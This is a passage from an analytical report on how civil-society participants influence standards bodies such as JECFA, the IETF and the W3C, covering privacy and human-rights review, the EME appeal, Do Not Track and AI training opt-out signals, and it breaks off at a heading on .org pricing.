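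At 30 pages an hour, a file of 10,000 pages takes one person about nine weeks of full-time work. A summary would save most of that time, but its author chooses what goes into it. EFSA, which had a panel of 21 scientists, found the problem with the timing of the heart readings only because it had results for each man. A committee could ask for the complete file together with an index that states the main result of every study, favourable or not. To hide a bad result, a company would then have to put a false statement in the index.

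Public members at Codex can usually read only JECFA's summaries, so they have to trust the people who read the rest of the evidence.

### Who reads the file

FAO chooses the JECFA experts who assess drug residues in food, and WHO chooses those who assess toxicity, according to FAO's *Calls for data and experts*. The WHO roster for 2026 to 2030 names 67 people. Most work or used to work for governments or universities, and at least three list private companies. Before a meeting, each selected expert must declare any interests related to the substances under review. In Bonn, the committee said that UN rules of this sort did not apply to the ESPGHAN researchers.

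The sharpest recent dispute over the rules came in 2023, when JECFA reviewed the sweetener aspartame and left its ADI at 40 milligrams per kilogram. Weeks earlier another WHO body, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), had classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic. In *Did a Coca-Cola front group sway a WHO review of aspartame?*, the campaign group U.S. Right to Know said that at least six of the 13 JECFA panel members had ties to the International Life Sciences Institute, an industry-funded body founded by a Coca-Cola executive. According to *Revealed*, a Guardian article reprinted by the Consumers' Association of Penang, WHO answered that its rules cover interests from the previous four years and that, to its knowledge, the experts had not taken part in the institute's activities for at least ten.

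The disagreement between IARC and JECFA is weak evidence of bias. IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, and JECFA assesses how much of it people can safely eat, so both could be right. There is a stronger criticism of the four-year rule, because an expert whose career an industry body helped to build can satisfy it by waiting. A declaration limited to the substances under review may also miss an expert's work for the same companies on other products.

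WHO's *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame* (2023) describes all 25 IARC experts as free of conflicts of interest and notes that they reviewed only public studies, so an outsider could in principle repeat their work. A JECFA panel with no industry ties would still depend on studies that companies designed and paid for, many of which were never published.

In 2025 and 2026 JECFA's more pressing problem was money. It depends on donors, and Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025) reported that a fall in donations had led it to postpone its meeting on veterinary drugs. It also put off a review of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, and limited its October 2025 meeting to arsenic. The Chinese government supported the June 2026 meeting in Nanjing. Companies could easily make up the shortfall, and in 2012 the United States and the EU jointly raised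 the possibility of money from outside government. The Commission noted that any such money would have to meet FAO and WHO rules on independence. With the veterinary drugs meeting postponed, a government or campaign group with new evidence about one of these drugs has to wait for the experts to meet.

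## Turning public concerns into technical requirements

JECFA applies a safety factor whether or not a consumer group is following the review, because the factor is part of its method. Other standards bodies can similarly protect a public concern by turning it into a question that drafters have to answer for every specification. No charity can follow all of the IETF's working groups, but if every group has to answer a question about privacy, an advocate can concentrate on the few answers that look wrong.

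The IETF has tried to turn several public concerns into technical requirements. Standards authors must answer some of its questions, but they are free to ignore others, which appear in research papers.

### How binding the question is

The IETF publishes its specifications in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs), and every RFC must have a section on security. The rule dates from at least 1993. For years many authors met it with one sentence saying that the document did not discuss security, and Eric Rescorla and Brian Korver, who wrote the IETF's 2003 guide to these sections, judged most of the earlier ones weak. The requirement is effective mainly because security specialists review drafts before approval, and steering group members responsible for security can hold a document back until its authors fix a problem.

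Privacy has a weaker rule, because authors decide for themselves whether their document needs a privacy section. Some documents, such as one describing a method of compressing audio, may raise no privacy issue. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) lists questions for authors, modelled on the security guide. Alissa Cooper, the lead author, worked for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, and her co-authors included engineers from Skype and Nokia Siemens Networks. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that looks after the internet's long-term design, published the paper as guidance.

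One of the guide's questions puts the burden of proof on authors. If a protocol has several settings and the default is not the most protective, they should "explain why less protective defaults were chosen". But authors can overlook the guide. The IETF mailing list message *data minimization and previous work on privacy considerations* asks why a new draft on collecting less data does not mention the 2013 guide, which already had a section on the subject.

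Any participant in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) may review a draft against a published set of questions on human rights, but nobody is required to. *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (ten Oever and Cath, 2017) contained the first set, written for a group in the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's research arm. *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (Grover and ten Oever, 2024) revised the questions under 21 headings, including censorship, accessibility and remedy. Both documents are research output, not IETF standards. Grover and ten Oever also suggest interviewing the people a protocol affects and studying how it behaves once it is running. They advise reviewers to start early, because a review in the final round of comments seldom changes much.

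### Trying the questions on one protocol

The domain name system, or DNS, is a simple example of what people can find by asking these questions. When someone types the name of a cancer charity's website, their computer sends that name to a server called a resolver, which their internet provider usually runs. The resolver replies with the site's numerical address. In the original 1980s design, both messages travel as readable text.

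Grover and ten Oever ask, "Does the protocol expose the transmitted data over the wire?" DNS does, because when someone looks up a charity's website, the owner of a café's wifi, the internet provider or an agency tapping a cable can read the charity's name.

Cooper and colleagues ask, "What identifiers does the protocol use for distinguishing initiators of communications?" A DNS request carries the internet address of the sender's connection, so an observer can tie an interest in cancer to a particular household. They also ask how long anyone needs to keep the data. DNS does not require the resolver to record who asked for what, but nothing in the protocol prevents it.

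Grover and ten Oever also ask, "Does your protocol architecture facilitate censorship?" This architecture does, because a resolver that can read the name can also return a false address or no address at all.

Encryption deals with part of this. In 2016 and 2018, the IETF standardised two ways of encrypting these requests, which prevent people along the route from reading any request that uses them. The resolver still sees both the name and the sender. A browser can also send the encrypted requests to a resolver chosen by its maker, which takes control away from the internet provider. In the essay collection *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* (Farrell, Badii and colleagues), the security researcher Stephen Farrell calls this shift controversial. Farzaneh Badii, a human rights specialist, adds that some network operators object on grounds of child protection and police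 access. Web filtering, the subject Sexton took to the IETF in Yokohama, often works by reading these same requests.

The questions uncover a conflict between two public concerns but do not settle it. Grover and ten Oever state that they do not recommend how to balance one goal against another, and so do Cooper and colleagues. The working group has to decide that, so a public member who wants a say still has to be present.

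### Review at the W3C

Before a W3C specification can reach the last stages, its working group has to show that it asked for comments widely, including from specialist groups on accessibility, privacy, security and support for the world's languages. These groups give authors checklists to fill in. The first question on the privacy and security checklist is what information a feature exposes and for what purpose. Reviewers can mark a problem as needing resolution, and the W3C then expects the working group to settle it before the specification advances.

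Authors can still fill in the privacy section and get it wrong. In 2012 a W3C working group's draft specification let websites read a visitor's battery level without asking permission, stating that this had minimal impact on privacy. Three years later *The Leaking Battery*, a paper by Lukasz Olejnik and other outside researchers, showed that a script could use the readings to recognise the same device on different sites for a short time. Mozilla then removed websites' access to the feature in Firefox.

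| Concern | What authors must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Security (IETF) | Write a section in every document | Specialist reviewers and the steering group |
| Privacy (IETF) | Consider the questions and decide whether to write a section | No fixed reviewer |
| Human rights (IETF) | Nothing | Volunteers who choose to review a draft |
| Accessibility and privacy (W3C) | Seek review before the specification advances | Specialist groups, with W3C staff |

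### Why engineers resisted the human rights questions

In *The Technology We Choose to Create*, Cath investigates why the 2017 document had so little effect. She interviewed 65 people and spent two years on ethnography, studying the community by taking part in it. She had a stake in the subject because she wrote the document with ten Oever, although she describes her role as recording the group's work rather than steering it.

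In October 2014, two human rights advocates told the IETF that they wanted to study how protocols affect human rights. Three people formed the core of the group that took up this work: a lawyer who ran a digital rights organisation in Brazil, a technologist at a free expression charity in Britain, and an American engineer with long experience of the IETF and a background in communication rights. About 75 people took an active part between 2014 and 2017, roughly a third each from companies, non-governmental organisations and universities. Some meetings drew 120 people.

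Public members did far better here than at Codex by headcount, but only a few later RFCs contained a human rights section. One, a 2019 specification for logging in with a password, used the section to argue that the protocol was a weapon that people had a right to keep and bear. Cath thinks this subverted the idea. If the IETF had made the section compulsory, it might well have received more like this one.

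Cath traces the resistance to a belief that the IETF should not prescribe how people use its technology. The engineers she interviewed described standards as voluntary agreements that let separate networks work together. They usually used "connectivity" to mean links between machines, while the advocates meant people's ability to reach each other. Some engineers associated human rights with governments and with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, where diplomats make speeches about each other's countries. One engineer said participants were happy to refer to human rights, but that restricting companies' daily work was controversial.

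The engineers have a reasonable case. Because IETF standards are voluntary, a requirement that some operators reject could split the network. Designers also cannot foresee every use. Cooper and colleagues, who wanted more attention to privacy, point out that the same web protocol carries personal home pages and medical records, and that a system's privacy depends on choices other people make years later. And if the IETF starts ruling on which uses of the internet are good, governments will want to help decide, and some would like more censorship.

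Cath answers that the engineers' position is itself a preference. The IETF could have built a network with more points of control, and one engineer told her that the choice not to was a statement about people's ability to communicate directly. The objection to prescribing use also applies much better to human rights questions about what people may send than to those about what a protocol reveals to strangers, because the designers settle the second kind before any user has a choice.

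Culture may not explain all of the low uptake. Cath began with the most active contributors to the group's discussions and asked each interviewee to suggest others, so her interviews show how engineers reasoned but not how many of them agreed. Some people also overlooked the privacy guide, even though it avoided the language of human rights and had industry engineers among its authors. A simpler explanation for part of the low uptake is that no one had to answer the questions. Badii, who had published a critique of the effort with the political scientist Milton Mueller in 2018, lists further obstacles in her essay: rights conflict with one another, engineers often cannot tell in advance how a protocol will affect rights, and the market may not adopt a good protocol.

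### A concern the engineers adopted

Engineers at the IETF responded much faster to mass surveillance. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency, which showed that the agency was collecting internet traffic on a vast scale. IETF participants discussed the news informally at their July meeting, opened a mailing list in August, and held a crowded session on the subject in November. In early 2014 a workshop in London attracted 150 engineers and had a waiting list.

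Farrell and Tschofenig (2014) wrote the resulting statement, RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*. Farrell recalls that the final round of comments ran to more than 1,000 emails. Most people agreed with the message, but some disliked making it part of the IETF's formal rules. The steering group approved the statement in May 2014 as the consensus of the whole IETF.

"Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack" (RFC 7258) uses "attack" in a technical sense, to mean behaviour that defeats the intentions of the people communicating, without their agreement. Motive is irrelevant because a protocol cannot distinguish a police wiretap from a criminal one. Engineers already designed protocols to resist eavesdroppers, so applying the definition meant extending a familiar task to a much larger eavesdropper. They could do so without accepting any view about human rights or the NSA.

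RFC 7258 requires authors to have a good answer if asked whether mass surveillance is relevant to their work and how they have dealt with it, but it does not add another compulsory section to their documents. Any participant can ask, including a public member who lacks the skill to find a flaw themselves. Working groups have since cited the RFC to justify extra work on security.

Encryption then became much more common. A new version of TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, hid more of the exchange in which two computers set up a connection. The IETF also developed ways to encrypt DNS requests and built encryption into QUIC. According to Farrell, most email travelled between mail servers as readable text in 2013, but more than 90 per cent of it was encrypted by 2023. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began issuing free certificates in 2015, so owners of small websites no longer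 had to pay for encryption or set it up by hand.

It is hard to give civil society most of the credit for RFC 7258. The IETF's leaders had already published a statement against government limits on encryption in 1996, and in 2000 they declined to build wiretapping into their standards. The Snowden leaks gave engineers with these views a reason to act. Nothing in the record shows that an advocate changed the outcome. The acknowledgements thank 35 people for suggestions, including Joseph Lorenzo Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Avri Doria, who later helped to lead the human rights group, but do not record what either of them changed.

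Advocates probably had more effect on the preparation and deployment. Staff of the Center for Democracy and Technology worked at the IETF long before 2013. Cooper and colleagues published their guide a month after the first leaks, so most of the analysis was ready when engineers suddenly wanted it. Farrell and Tschofenig refer readers to it for the link between surveillance and privacy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, helped found Let's Encrypt with Mozilla and the University of Michigan.

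Commercial tracking is a harder test of the engineers' values. RFC 7258 explicitly includes companies that monitor people lawfully but with little regard for privacy. Farrell writes that engineers have been much less annoyed about tracking by their own major employers than about the NSA. He accepts that protocols cannot do much about companies that trade data behind the scenes, but still thinks the technical community has failed to treat advertising surveillance as an attack. Encryption also did those employers little harm, because it shuts out observers along the route but still lets the website at the other end read everything.

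### The cookie rule that browsers ignored

The IETF once wrote a rule against advertising tracking. A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser and gets back on later visits, which lets a shop remember what is in a basket. If a news page contains an advertisement that the browser fetches from an advertising company, the company can set its own cookie containing, for example, the number 4417. When the reader later opens a health site that uses the same company, the browser sends 4417 back, and the company learns that one person visited both sites. Engineers call this a third-party cookie because it belongs to neither the reader nor the site.

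David Kristol of Bell Labs and Lou Montulli of Netscape wrote the first cookie standard, which the IETF published in 1997. It required browsers to refuse most third-party cookies. Browser makers could offer a setting to allow them, but it had to be off by default. Netscape and Microsoft, whose browsers most people used, ignored this rule and left third-party cookies on. The IETF repeated the rule in a revised standard in 2000, again without effect. In 2011 it dropped the rule and published a standard that described what browsers actually did, leaving the treatment of third-party cookies to browser makers.

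Browser makers changed their policies on tracking when it suited their business. Mozilla began blocking cookies from known trackers by default in 2019, and Apple blocked all third-party cookies in Safari in 2020. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, announced in 2020 that Chrome would drop third-party cookies and in 2025 that it would keep them. Do Not Track, a signal that let users ask sites not to follow them, also depended on companies that profited from tracking.

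Google had used the same browser, Chrome, to push for encryption. In 2018 Chrome began to label every unencrypted page "not secure", which gave website owners a strong reason to switch. The IETF's documents on encryption and on cookies were both clear, but the outcomes differed because of what the browser makers wanted.

Individual websites have a similar gap in accessibility. Grover and ten Oever give the example of HTML, the language of web pages, which requires a text description for almost every image so that software can read it aloud to blind people. In 2025, WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation that tests a million home pages each year, found that more than half had images without a description.

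### Preferences about AI crawlers

The IETF is working on a concern that publishers raised. AI developers collect training material with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. Websites can ask crawlers to stay away through a robots.txt file, but they have to list each crawler by name. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group, AI Preferences, to standardise how a site states what AI developers may do with its content. The group's charter, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *IETF AI Preferences Working Group*, covers the development, deployment and use of AI models.

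The standard would express a preference but not block anyone. According to IETF minutes, the group is not creating technical enforcement. The privacy guide describes an earlier IETF group that attached instructions to data about a person's location, such as when to delete it. The group could not make recipients obey, but Cooper and colleagues wrote that if users cannot express preferences at all, "we can guarantee their preferences will not be honored".

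A public member has one of the main drafting roles this time. Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank that campaigns for shared digital resources, and Martin Thomson of Mozilla are defining the terms that sites would use in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026).

Agreement on the terms has been slow. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) describes how participants argued in 2025 about a broad category for AI use beyond training. That October, according to a later Open Future update, they moved from categories based on an AI system's inputs towards categories based on its outputs. By March 2026 the group had removed many of the contentious terms, according to the IETF's minutes. The August version of the draft, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), still carried a notice that it did not reflect the group's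 consensus.

Four companies then went ahead with a proposal of their own. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft that would let a site refuse AI training by all crawlers with a few lines in robots.txt. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to support it by 2027. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* lists Kelley as its only author, and the IETF's page for the draft states that it has no formal standing. The companies' promise may matter more than the draft's status. Alissa Cooper, who led the privacy guide and later chaired the IETF, thinks the signal could become the usual method whatever the working group decides (*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, 2026).

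The new lines would help publishers because existing crawlers can read them and a site would no longer have to keep up with a growing list of crawler names. The draft uses the working group's definition of training, which participants had nearly agreed on. It has no equivalent signal for search, although Google and Microsoft run almost all web search and Cooper reports that the group had provisionally agreed on most of a definition for that too. The draft also does not settle what happens when an AI system fetches a page to answer someone's question, which the working group is still disputing.

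Companies are also handling the same lines differently, as Southern (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that at Google the lines will also cover grounding, the use of web pages to support answers from its Gemini models. Microsoft will stop honouring its older opt-out on 1 March 2027, so sites that relied on it have to switch. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the signal a voluntary effort, and the company is keeping its existing crawler controls alongside it. Publishers have some outside support, because most of the largest American and European developers have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to respect machine-readable preferences.

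Whoever runs a website writes its robots.txt, so an ordinary user who posts photographs or medical experiences on a forum cannot attach a preference to them unless the forum provides a way. Readers' interests may also conflict with the publisher's. For example, a blind person might use an AI tool to describe a page, and a broad refusal of AI use could block it. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* lists a November 2025 draft on such questions, *AI Preferences Signaling: End User Impact*. It is an individual submission like Kelley's, and the working group has not adopted it.

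## Deciding when members cannot agree

The chairs of the IETF's AI Preferences group will eventually have to decide whether the remaining disputes over its vocabulary should hold up the standard. The IETF requires them to judge whether the group has answered each objection. They cannot put the decision to a vote, as governments at Codex did over ractopamine, and no bloc of participants can veto it, as an FSC chamber can. The W3C starts from much the same question, but an objector there can go to a higher body and, in rare cases, members can vote on the decision.

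### The objection that nobody answered

Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains rough consensus with an invented case. A working group has over a hundred active participants, and nearly all of them want to approve a protocol. A few people object that it will congest the network and cannot slow down when that happens. Nobody answers them, and when the chair asks for final comments, a hundred people write that the document is ready. Resnick argues that the group does not have even rough consensus, because the objection is still open.

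In the other case, half a dozen experts are designing a protocol, and one of them prefers an algorithm that runs especially well on his company's hardware. The rest explain that the existing algorithm is better understood and works acceptably on that hardware too. The objector then gets a hundred people to write in to support him, mostly colleagues, some of them from the sales department. The chair asks each of them for new information and hears nothing back. Resnick thinks the chair can go ahead, even though only five people are in favour and a hundred are against.

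This rule is good for a charity with one engineer, because a company gains nothing by sending more people. Resnick adds that an issue stays open even if the person who raised it leaves, which helps someone who could afford to attend only one meeting. Giving up does not count as agreement. If a tired objector says "do what you want", or drops one complaint in exchange for another, the chair should treat the technical problem as unresolved.

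The group must address an objection but need not accommodate it. Participants can accept that a flaw is real and still decide that fixing it is not worthwhile. The chair then judges whether they considered it properly. An objector can appeal against that judgement. A technical error is always a valid ground, but someone who objects that a protocol harms its users must first show that the harm is a fault in the design. The rule also works against campaigners who rely on numbers, because a hundred supporters who send the same email carry as little weight as a hundred sales staff.

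Chairs do not have to follow Resnick's document, which the IETF approved as a set of principles without changing any rule. Chairs often gauge a room by asking each side to hum, so that nobody can count hands. Resnick wants the hum to start the discussion, and he complains that some chairs simply go with the louder side. Under older IETF guidance, the dominant view was generally supposed to prevail. One reviewer wrote in *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) that Resnick's draft went well beyond existing practice instead of just clarifying it. Resnick concedes that much of what the IETF does is inconsistent with his principles.

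### Formal objections and the end of the Director

Anyone can file a formal objection to a W3C decision, whether or not they belong to a member organisation. Under the process rules in W3C (2023), the objector has to give reasons and should propose a change that would remove the objection. Staff have up to 90 days to broker an agreement. If they fail, they have 45 days to convene a council, which has another 45 days before it must explain any delay. An objector can therefore hold up a draft for about six months, even if the working group has already answered the point. An IETF participant cannot count on being able to do this.

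Until 2023, the W3C's Director, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, made the final decision. When the W3C tried out a replacement, it wrote in its notes on the experiment that any new mechanism would need to inspire the same confidence in its fairness and depth of analysis. The resulting council consists of the members of two boards, one that advises on how the W3C runs and one on the web's technical architecture. It decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by simple majority. Two members with the same employer who vote the same way count as one vote. Discussions are confidential, but the council must publish a report with its reasons and any minority opinion.

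The W3C expects objectors to convince the council. Someone who says only that a feature is "bad for privacy" should not expect the council to do the research. The W3C says this keeps decisions quick and the council's workload bearable, which is reasonable, but it favours organisations with staff to write the case. The W3C also tells the council to remember that objectors often speak for people whose views are under-represented in the working group, and to give due weight to the working group's decision.

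The W3C lists ten completed cases under the new process. The council overruled the objections in five, upheld one, and adopted a staff recommendation without a full hearing in three. It delegated the remaining case, on advertising technology, to the chief executive. We cannot judge from these outcomes how public members have fared, because companies object too. One of the overruled objections was to a statement of privacy principles, which then went through.

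Anyone who dislikes a council decision can appeal it only with the help of member organisations. One member's representative must request the appeal within three weeks, and 5 per cent of members must then support it within a week of the W3C's announcement. All members then vote to approve or reject the decision, and under the 2023 rules it is overturned if more reject it than approve it. W3C (2025) raised the threshold for appeal votes with low turnout, so a small, determined minority will probably find it harder to overturn a decision. The same revision added a stage for refining a working group's charter, the document that sets its scope, so that people can settle disagreements before anyone has to object formally.

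### A promise not to sue

The W3C had its first appeal in 2017, when the Director still settled disagreements. It was over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a browser interface for copy-protected video. A Netflix film arrives in the browser encrypted, and a closed piece of software called the content decryption module unlocks it under the owner's conditions. EME lets the web page find that module and exchange messages with it, so viewers do not have to install a plug-in. Several W3C members proposed EME in February 2012, according to W3C (2016). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) filed a formal objection to the whole idea, and Berners-Lee overrode it in 2013.

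The EFF then turned to the laws that apply to the modules. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, like similar laws elsewhere, forbids people to bypass copy protection even when their purpose is otherwise legal. Security researchers fear being sued for publishing flaws they find this way. The EFF cited Jay Radcliffe, a security consultant with type 1 diabetes who, on his lawyer's advice, had avoided testing insulin pumps. He did not trust the pumps and injected himself by hand.

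When the working group's charter came up for extension, the EFF objected again and offered a compromise. Every participant in the group would promise never to use these laws to sue anyone for bypassing the copy protection in an EME product, publishing a version that did not comply with the standard, or disclosing a flaw. Companies could still sue for copyright infringement. The EFF modeled this on the W3C's patent policy, under which members let anyone use their patents to build a W3C standard.

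Some members doubted that the laws applied to EME. The EFF replied that those members had nothing to lose, since the promise would matter only if they were wrong. It also answered the complaint that many possible plaintiffs did not belong to the W3C, saying that the patent policy has the same gap and is still useful. These are good answers, but the promise covered far more than research. A film studio would have given up its most direct claim against someone who distributed a tool for unlocking films, and would have had to prove infringement instead.

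A W3C task force spent several months on the proposal. According to the W3C, a large majority of members did not want the promise, either as written or in another member's version. The W3C added that it generally lets an existing group continue its work when members cannot agree. It extended the group's charter, and the chair, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, later ruled the promise outside the group's scope.

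In spring 2017 members reviewed the finished text. According to the EFF, dozens refused to support it without some protection, including the German National Library, Britain's Royal National Institute of Blind People and the browser maker Brave. The W3C keeps members' votes confidential, so the public knows only about those who agreed to be named. Joseph Lorenzo Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology believed there were 23 formal objections. Hall (2017) proposed a much narrower promise that would cover only researchers who examined products for privacy and security flaws. He gave the battery research as an example of work he wanted to protect, and predicted that his idea would leave everyone a little upset.

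Netflix's representative, Mark Watson, had supported giving researchers some certainty, but he had written earlier that a legally binding promise would not work and that the EFF showed little interest in alternatives. When asked about Hall's version, Watson (2017) replied that he had nothing new to say. According to the EFF, the W3C's chief executive then effectively killed the proposal.

Berners-Lee announced his decision on 6 July. In the W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017), staff writing on his behalf sorted the objections into seven groups.

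| Objection | Director's answer | Change he announced |
|---|---|---|
| Too little protection for users | The text already covered it | Editors gathered the scattered security rules together |
| Hard to use in free software | EME includes a simple open system, and browsers may leave EME out | None |
| No common design for decryption modules | Overruled, but open for a later version | None |
| No promise not to sue | Overruled as the request of a minority | None, though he urged companies not to sue researchers |
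| Barriers for disabled people | EME is better than the older methods | A clarification that captions stay usable |
| Barriers for new companies | New browsers had managed to support EME | None |
| Films lost to archives | A matter for copyright law | None |

The EFF appealed, withdrew the appeal for procedural reasons, and refiled it on 21 July. EFF (2017) argued that the W3C had never formally asked its members about a promise, and wanted them to vote on whether to negotiate one before EME became a standard. More than 5 per cent of members backed an appeal, but members could vote only on whether they approved of the Director's decision, so those who wanted both EME and the promise had no way to say so. Rejecting the decision would not have produced a promise either. According to Mercier (2017), the W3C's head of communications, it would have led to further conversation about next steps.

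On 18 September, W3C (2017) reported that 108 members had voted for the decision and 57 against, with 20 abstaining. Fewer than half of the W3C's 400 or more members took part. Of those that took a side, 65.5 per cent approved, slightly less than the two thirds that an FSC motion needs. But the FSC requires supporters of a change to win that majority, while the W3C's appeal rules required objectors to outnumber supporters. The W3C made EME a standard, and the EFF resigned, writing in its letter that a core of supporters had imposed its will on the rest.

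Jeff Jaffe, the W3C's chief executive, replied in *Reflections on the EME debate* that the critics had raised valid points about security, privacy and accessibility in early drafts, and that the working group had improved all three in response. He may well be right about the early drafts, since the final text bars decryption modules from making their own network connections and requires a way for users to clear stored data. But the changes Berners-Lee announced in July mostly moved or clarified existing text.

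The EFF argues, in reply to Jaffe, that outsiders cannot safely check whether a module obeys those rules. The W3C had conceded that the standard could not technically enforce complete protection. On accessibility, the standard keeps captions usable where someone has supplied them. But warning people with epilepsy about flashing scenes across a whole film catalogue would in practice require software to scan the films, and that software would first have to bypass the copy protection.

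### Why the better argument did not help

By 2016 all five main browsers had EME, as Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a Recommendation or Web Standard* notes. EME's editors came mainly from Google, Microsoft and Netflix. If the talks failed, viewers would go on watching films through EME as before, and the companies would lose only the W3C's approval. Deployment even became an argument for approval, because the W3C requires a standard to be suitable for wide use. In 2016 it pointed out that almost every browser already had EME. The record industry's association called the 2017 vote "a victory for common sense" for the same reason.

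In the W3C's *On EME in HTML5*, Berners-Lee wrote that the W3C had no power to forbid anything, and compared it to King Canute, who could not hold back the tide. He also thought that users were safer with copy protection inside the browser than in a separate app. The EFF thought the W3C did have power, because many companies hold patents on copy protection and the W3C was the one place where they would promise not to enforce them against one another's products. If that promise was worth a lot to the companies, the W3C could have asked for something in return. But they had shipped EME years before the standard was final, which suggests that they could manage without it.

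The narrow promise is the best evidence on this point. Hall had removed the part that a film studio had most reason to fear, but this made no difference. The companies did not need to answer his argument because they could get what they wanted without his agreement.

Resnick's rules probably would not have saved the promise. He would have objected to the Director's remark that only a minority wanted it, because counting supporters does not answer an objection. A chair could still have found that members had considered the promise for months and decided against it. Today's W3C council might have been more sympathetic, because many of its members come from the technical board, which said in 2015 that W3C policy should protect independent security testing. But the council can only uphold or overrule an objection and recommend a way forward, so it could not have made Netflix sign the promise.

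The objectors had their best chance earlier, in 2016, when the working group needed a new charter. The group continued by default, so the companies could wait. If W3C groups had to disband when members could not agree on renewal, the companies would have had to bargain or take the work elsewhere.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser signal that asked websites not to track a user, but websites were free to ignore it. The W3C set up a working group to define how sites should respond to the signal, and the group first met in person in September 2011. Its roughly 110 members included privacy campaigners, academics, browser makers and advertising associations.

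Public members had the technical skill that they often lack elsewhere. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student, had written code for Firefox that blocked tracking cookies. The EFF wrote that campaigners kept adjusting their proposals to fit how websites work, and that the advertising industry offered very little in return. Participants disagreed about what data sites could collect and keep, which engineering could not settle. They also disagreed about defaults. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer would send the Do Not Track signal unless users turned it off, and advertisers objected that the browser maker, not the user, would be making the choice.

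Mayer resigned from the Do Not Track working group in July 2013. In his letter, reprinted in AdExchanger's *Jonathan Mayer To 'Do Not Track' Working Group*, he counted 10 meetings, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails. At least 23 issues were still open, and the group was 18 months behind its first deadline. He had earlier told AdExchanger that with so many vested interests it was hard for one graduate student to make a difference.

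That summer the chairs rejected a counterproposal from the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry umbrella organization. In September the alliance left, complaining that the working group had "reached the end of its useful life". The working group had still not defined "tracking", according to Inside Privacy (2013). Peter Swire, who had just stepped down as co-chair, saw no workable path to a standard that both sides would actively support.

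Three of the alliance's members stayed in the group. In Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*, the general counsel of the Interactive Advertising Bureau explains that if only two parties remained in the talks, they would write the standard, and "We can't allow that to happen." Advertisers evidently thought that a standard written without them could harm them, perhaps because regulators might adopt it. It would be unfair to conclude that the industry had planned the deadlock, since the alliance said it had spent two years on the talks in good faith, and there were also terms the campaigners would not accept. The EFF thought a weak standard would be worse than none, because advertisers could use it to tell legislators that they had solved the problem.

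Both sides therefore preferred failure to the other's terms, but failure hurt the campaigners much more. Each month without a standard let the advertisers continue ordinary tracking, which was what they wanted. Meanwhile, the campaigners used up unpaid time and the public attention that had brought the industry to negotiate. The W3C's habit of letting groups continue made this worse. It extended the group's charter in March 2013 despite calls to stop. Lee Tien of the EFF argued that the W3C harmed itself by avoiding a decision on whether to go on, and that there was no shame in admitting that the group could not reach consensus.

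A vote would not have saved the signal either. The campaigners might have won one in a group that included regulators and friendly browser makers, but websites would have been free to ignore the result, as browsers had ignored the IETF's rule on third-party cookies. John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog concluded in 2013 that the problem required legislation.

The group continued for more than five years after that, until the W3C closed it in January 2019 because too few browsers and websites had adopted its work. Apple removed the setting from Safari the same year, partly because sites could use the signal to help recognise a visitor. Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in 2025.

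### The same signal with a law behind it

In 2020 a group that included Mozilla, Brave, DuckDuckGo and the EFF launched Global Privacy Control, which is technically almost identical to Do Not Track. A browser with Do Not Track switched on adds the line "DNT: 1" to each request, and one with Global Privacy Control adds "Sec-GPC: 1". The new signal is a narrower request. It covers selling the user's data or sharing it for targeted advertising, but not a site's collection of data for its own purposes.

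California had meanwhile given its residents a legal right to stop businesses from selling their data, and its rules require businesses to treat a signal such as Global Privacy Control as a valid request. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million after the state's attorney general accused it of, among other things, ignoring the signal. Colorado began requiring sites to honour it in July 2024. Oregon and Delaware introduced similar duties in January 2026, bringing the number of US states with such a requirement to about a dozen.

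An advertiser in those states gains nothing by prolonging talks about what the signal means, because the law already defines the advertiser's obligations. Elsewhere, sites can generally still ignore the signal. Even where the law applies, the signal does little to stop a large platform from using its own records to sell advertising on its own pages.

Browser makers were the other obstacle. Firefox and Brave offered the signal, but Chrome, Safari and Edge had no built-in setting in October 2025, when California passed a law requiring browsers to include one from 1 January 2027. The W3C's Privacy Working Group has also taken up the signal. Its task is much easier than its predecessor's, because it has to specify how a browser sends the request and can leave legislators to define "sell" and "share".

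## Appeals, regulators and walking out

Public members who lose inside a standards body can turn to an outside authority, appeal under the body's rules, or leave. Privacy campaigners lost to advertisers at the W3C but later got much of what they wanted from California's legislature. At ICANN, two disputes over .org, the domain ending that many charities use, tested the first two options within a year of each other.

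### The price cap on .org

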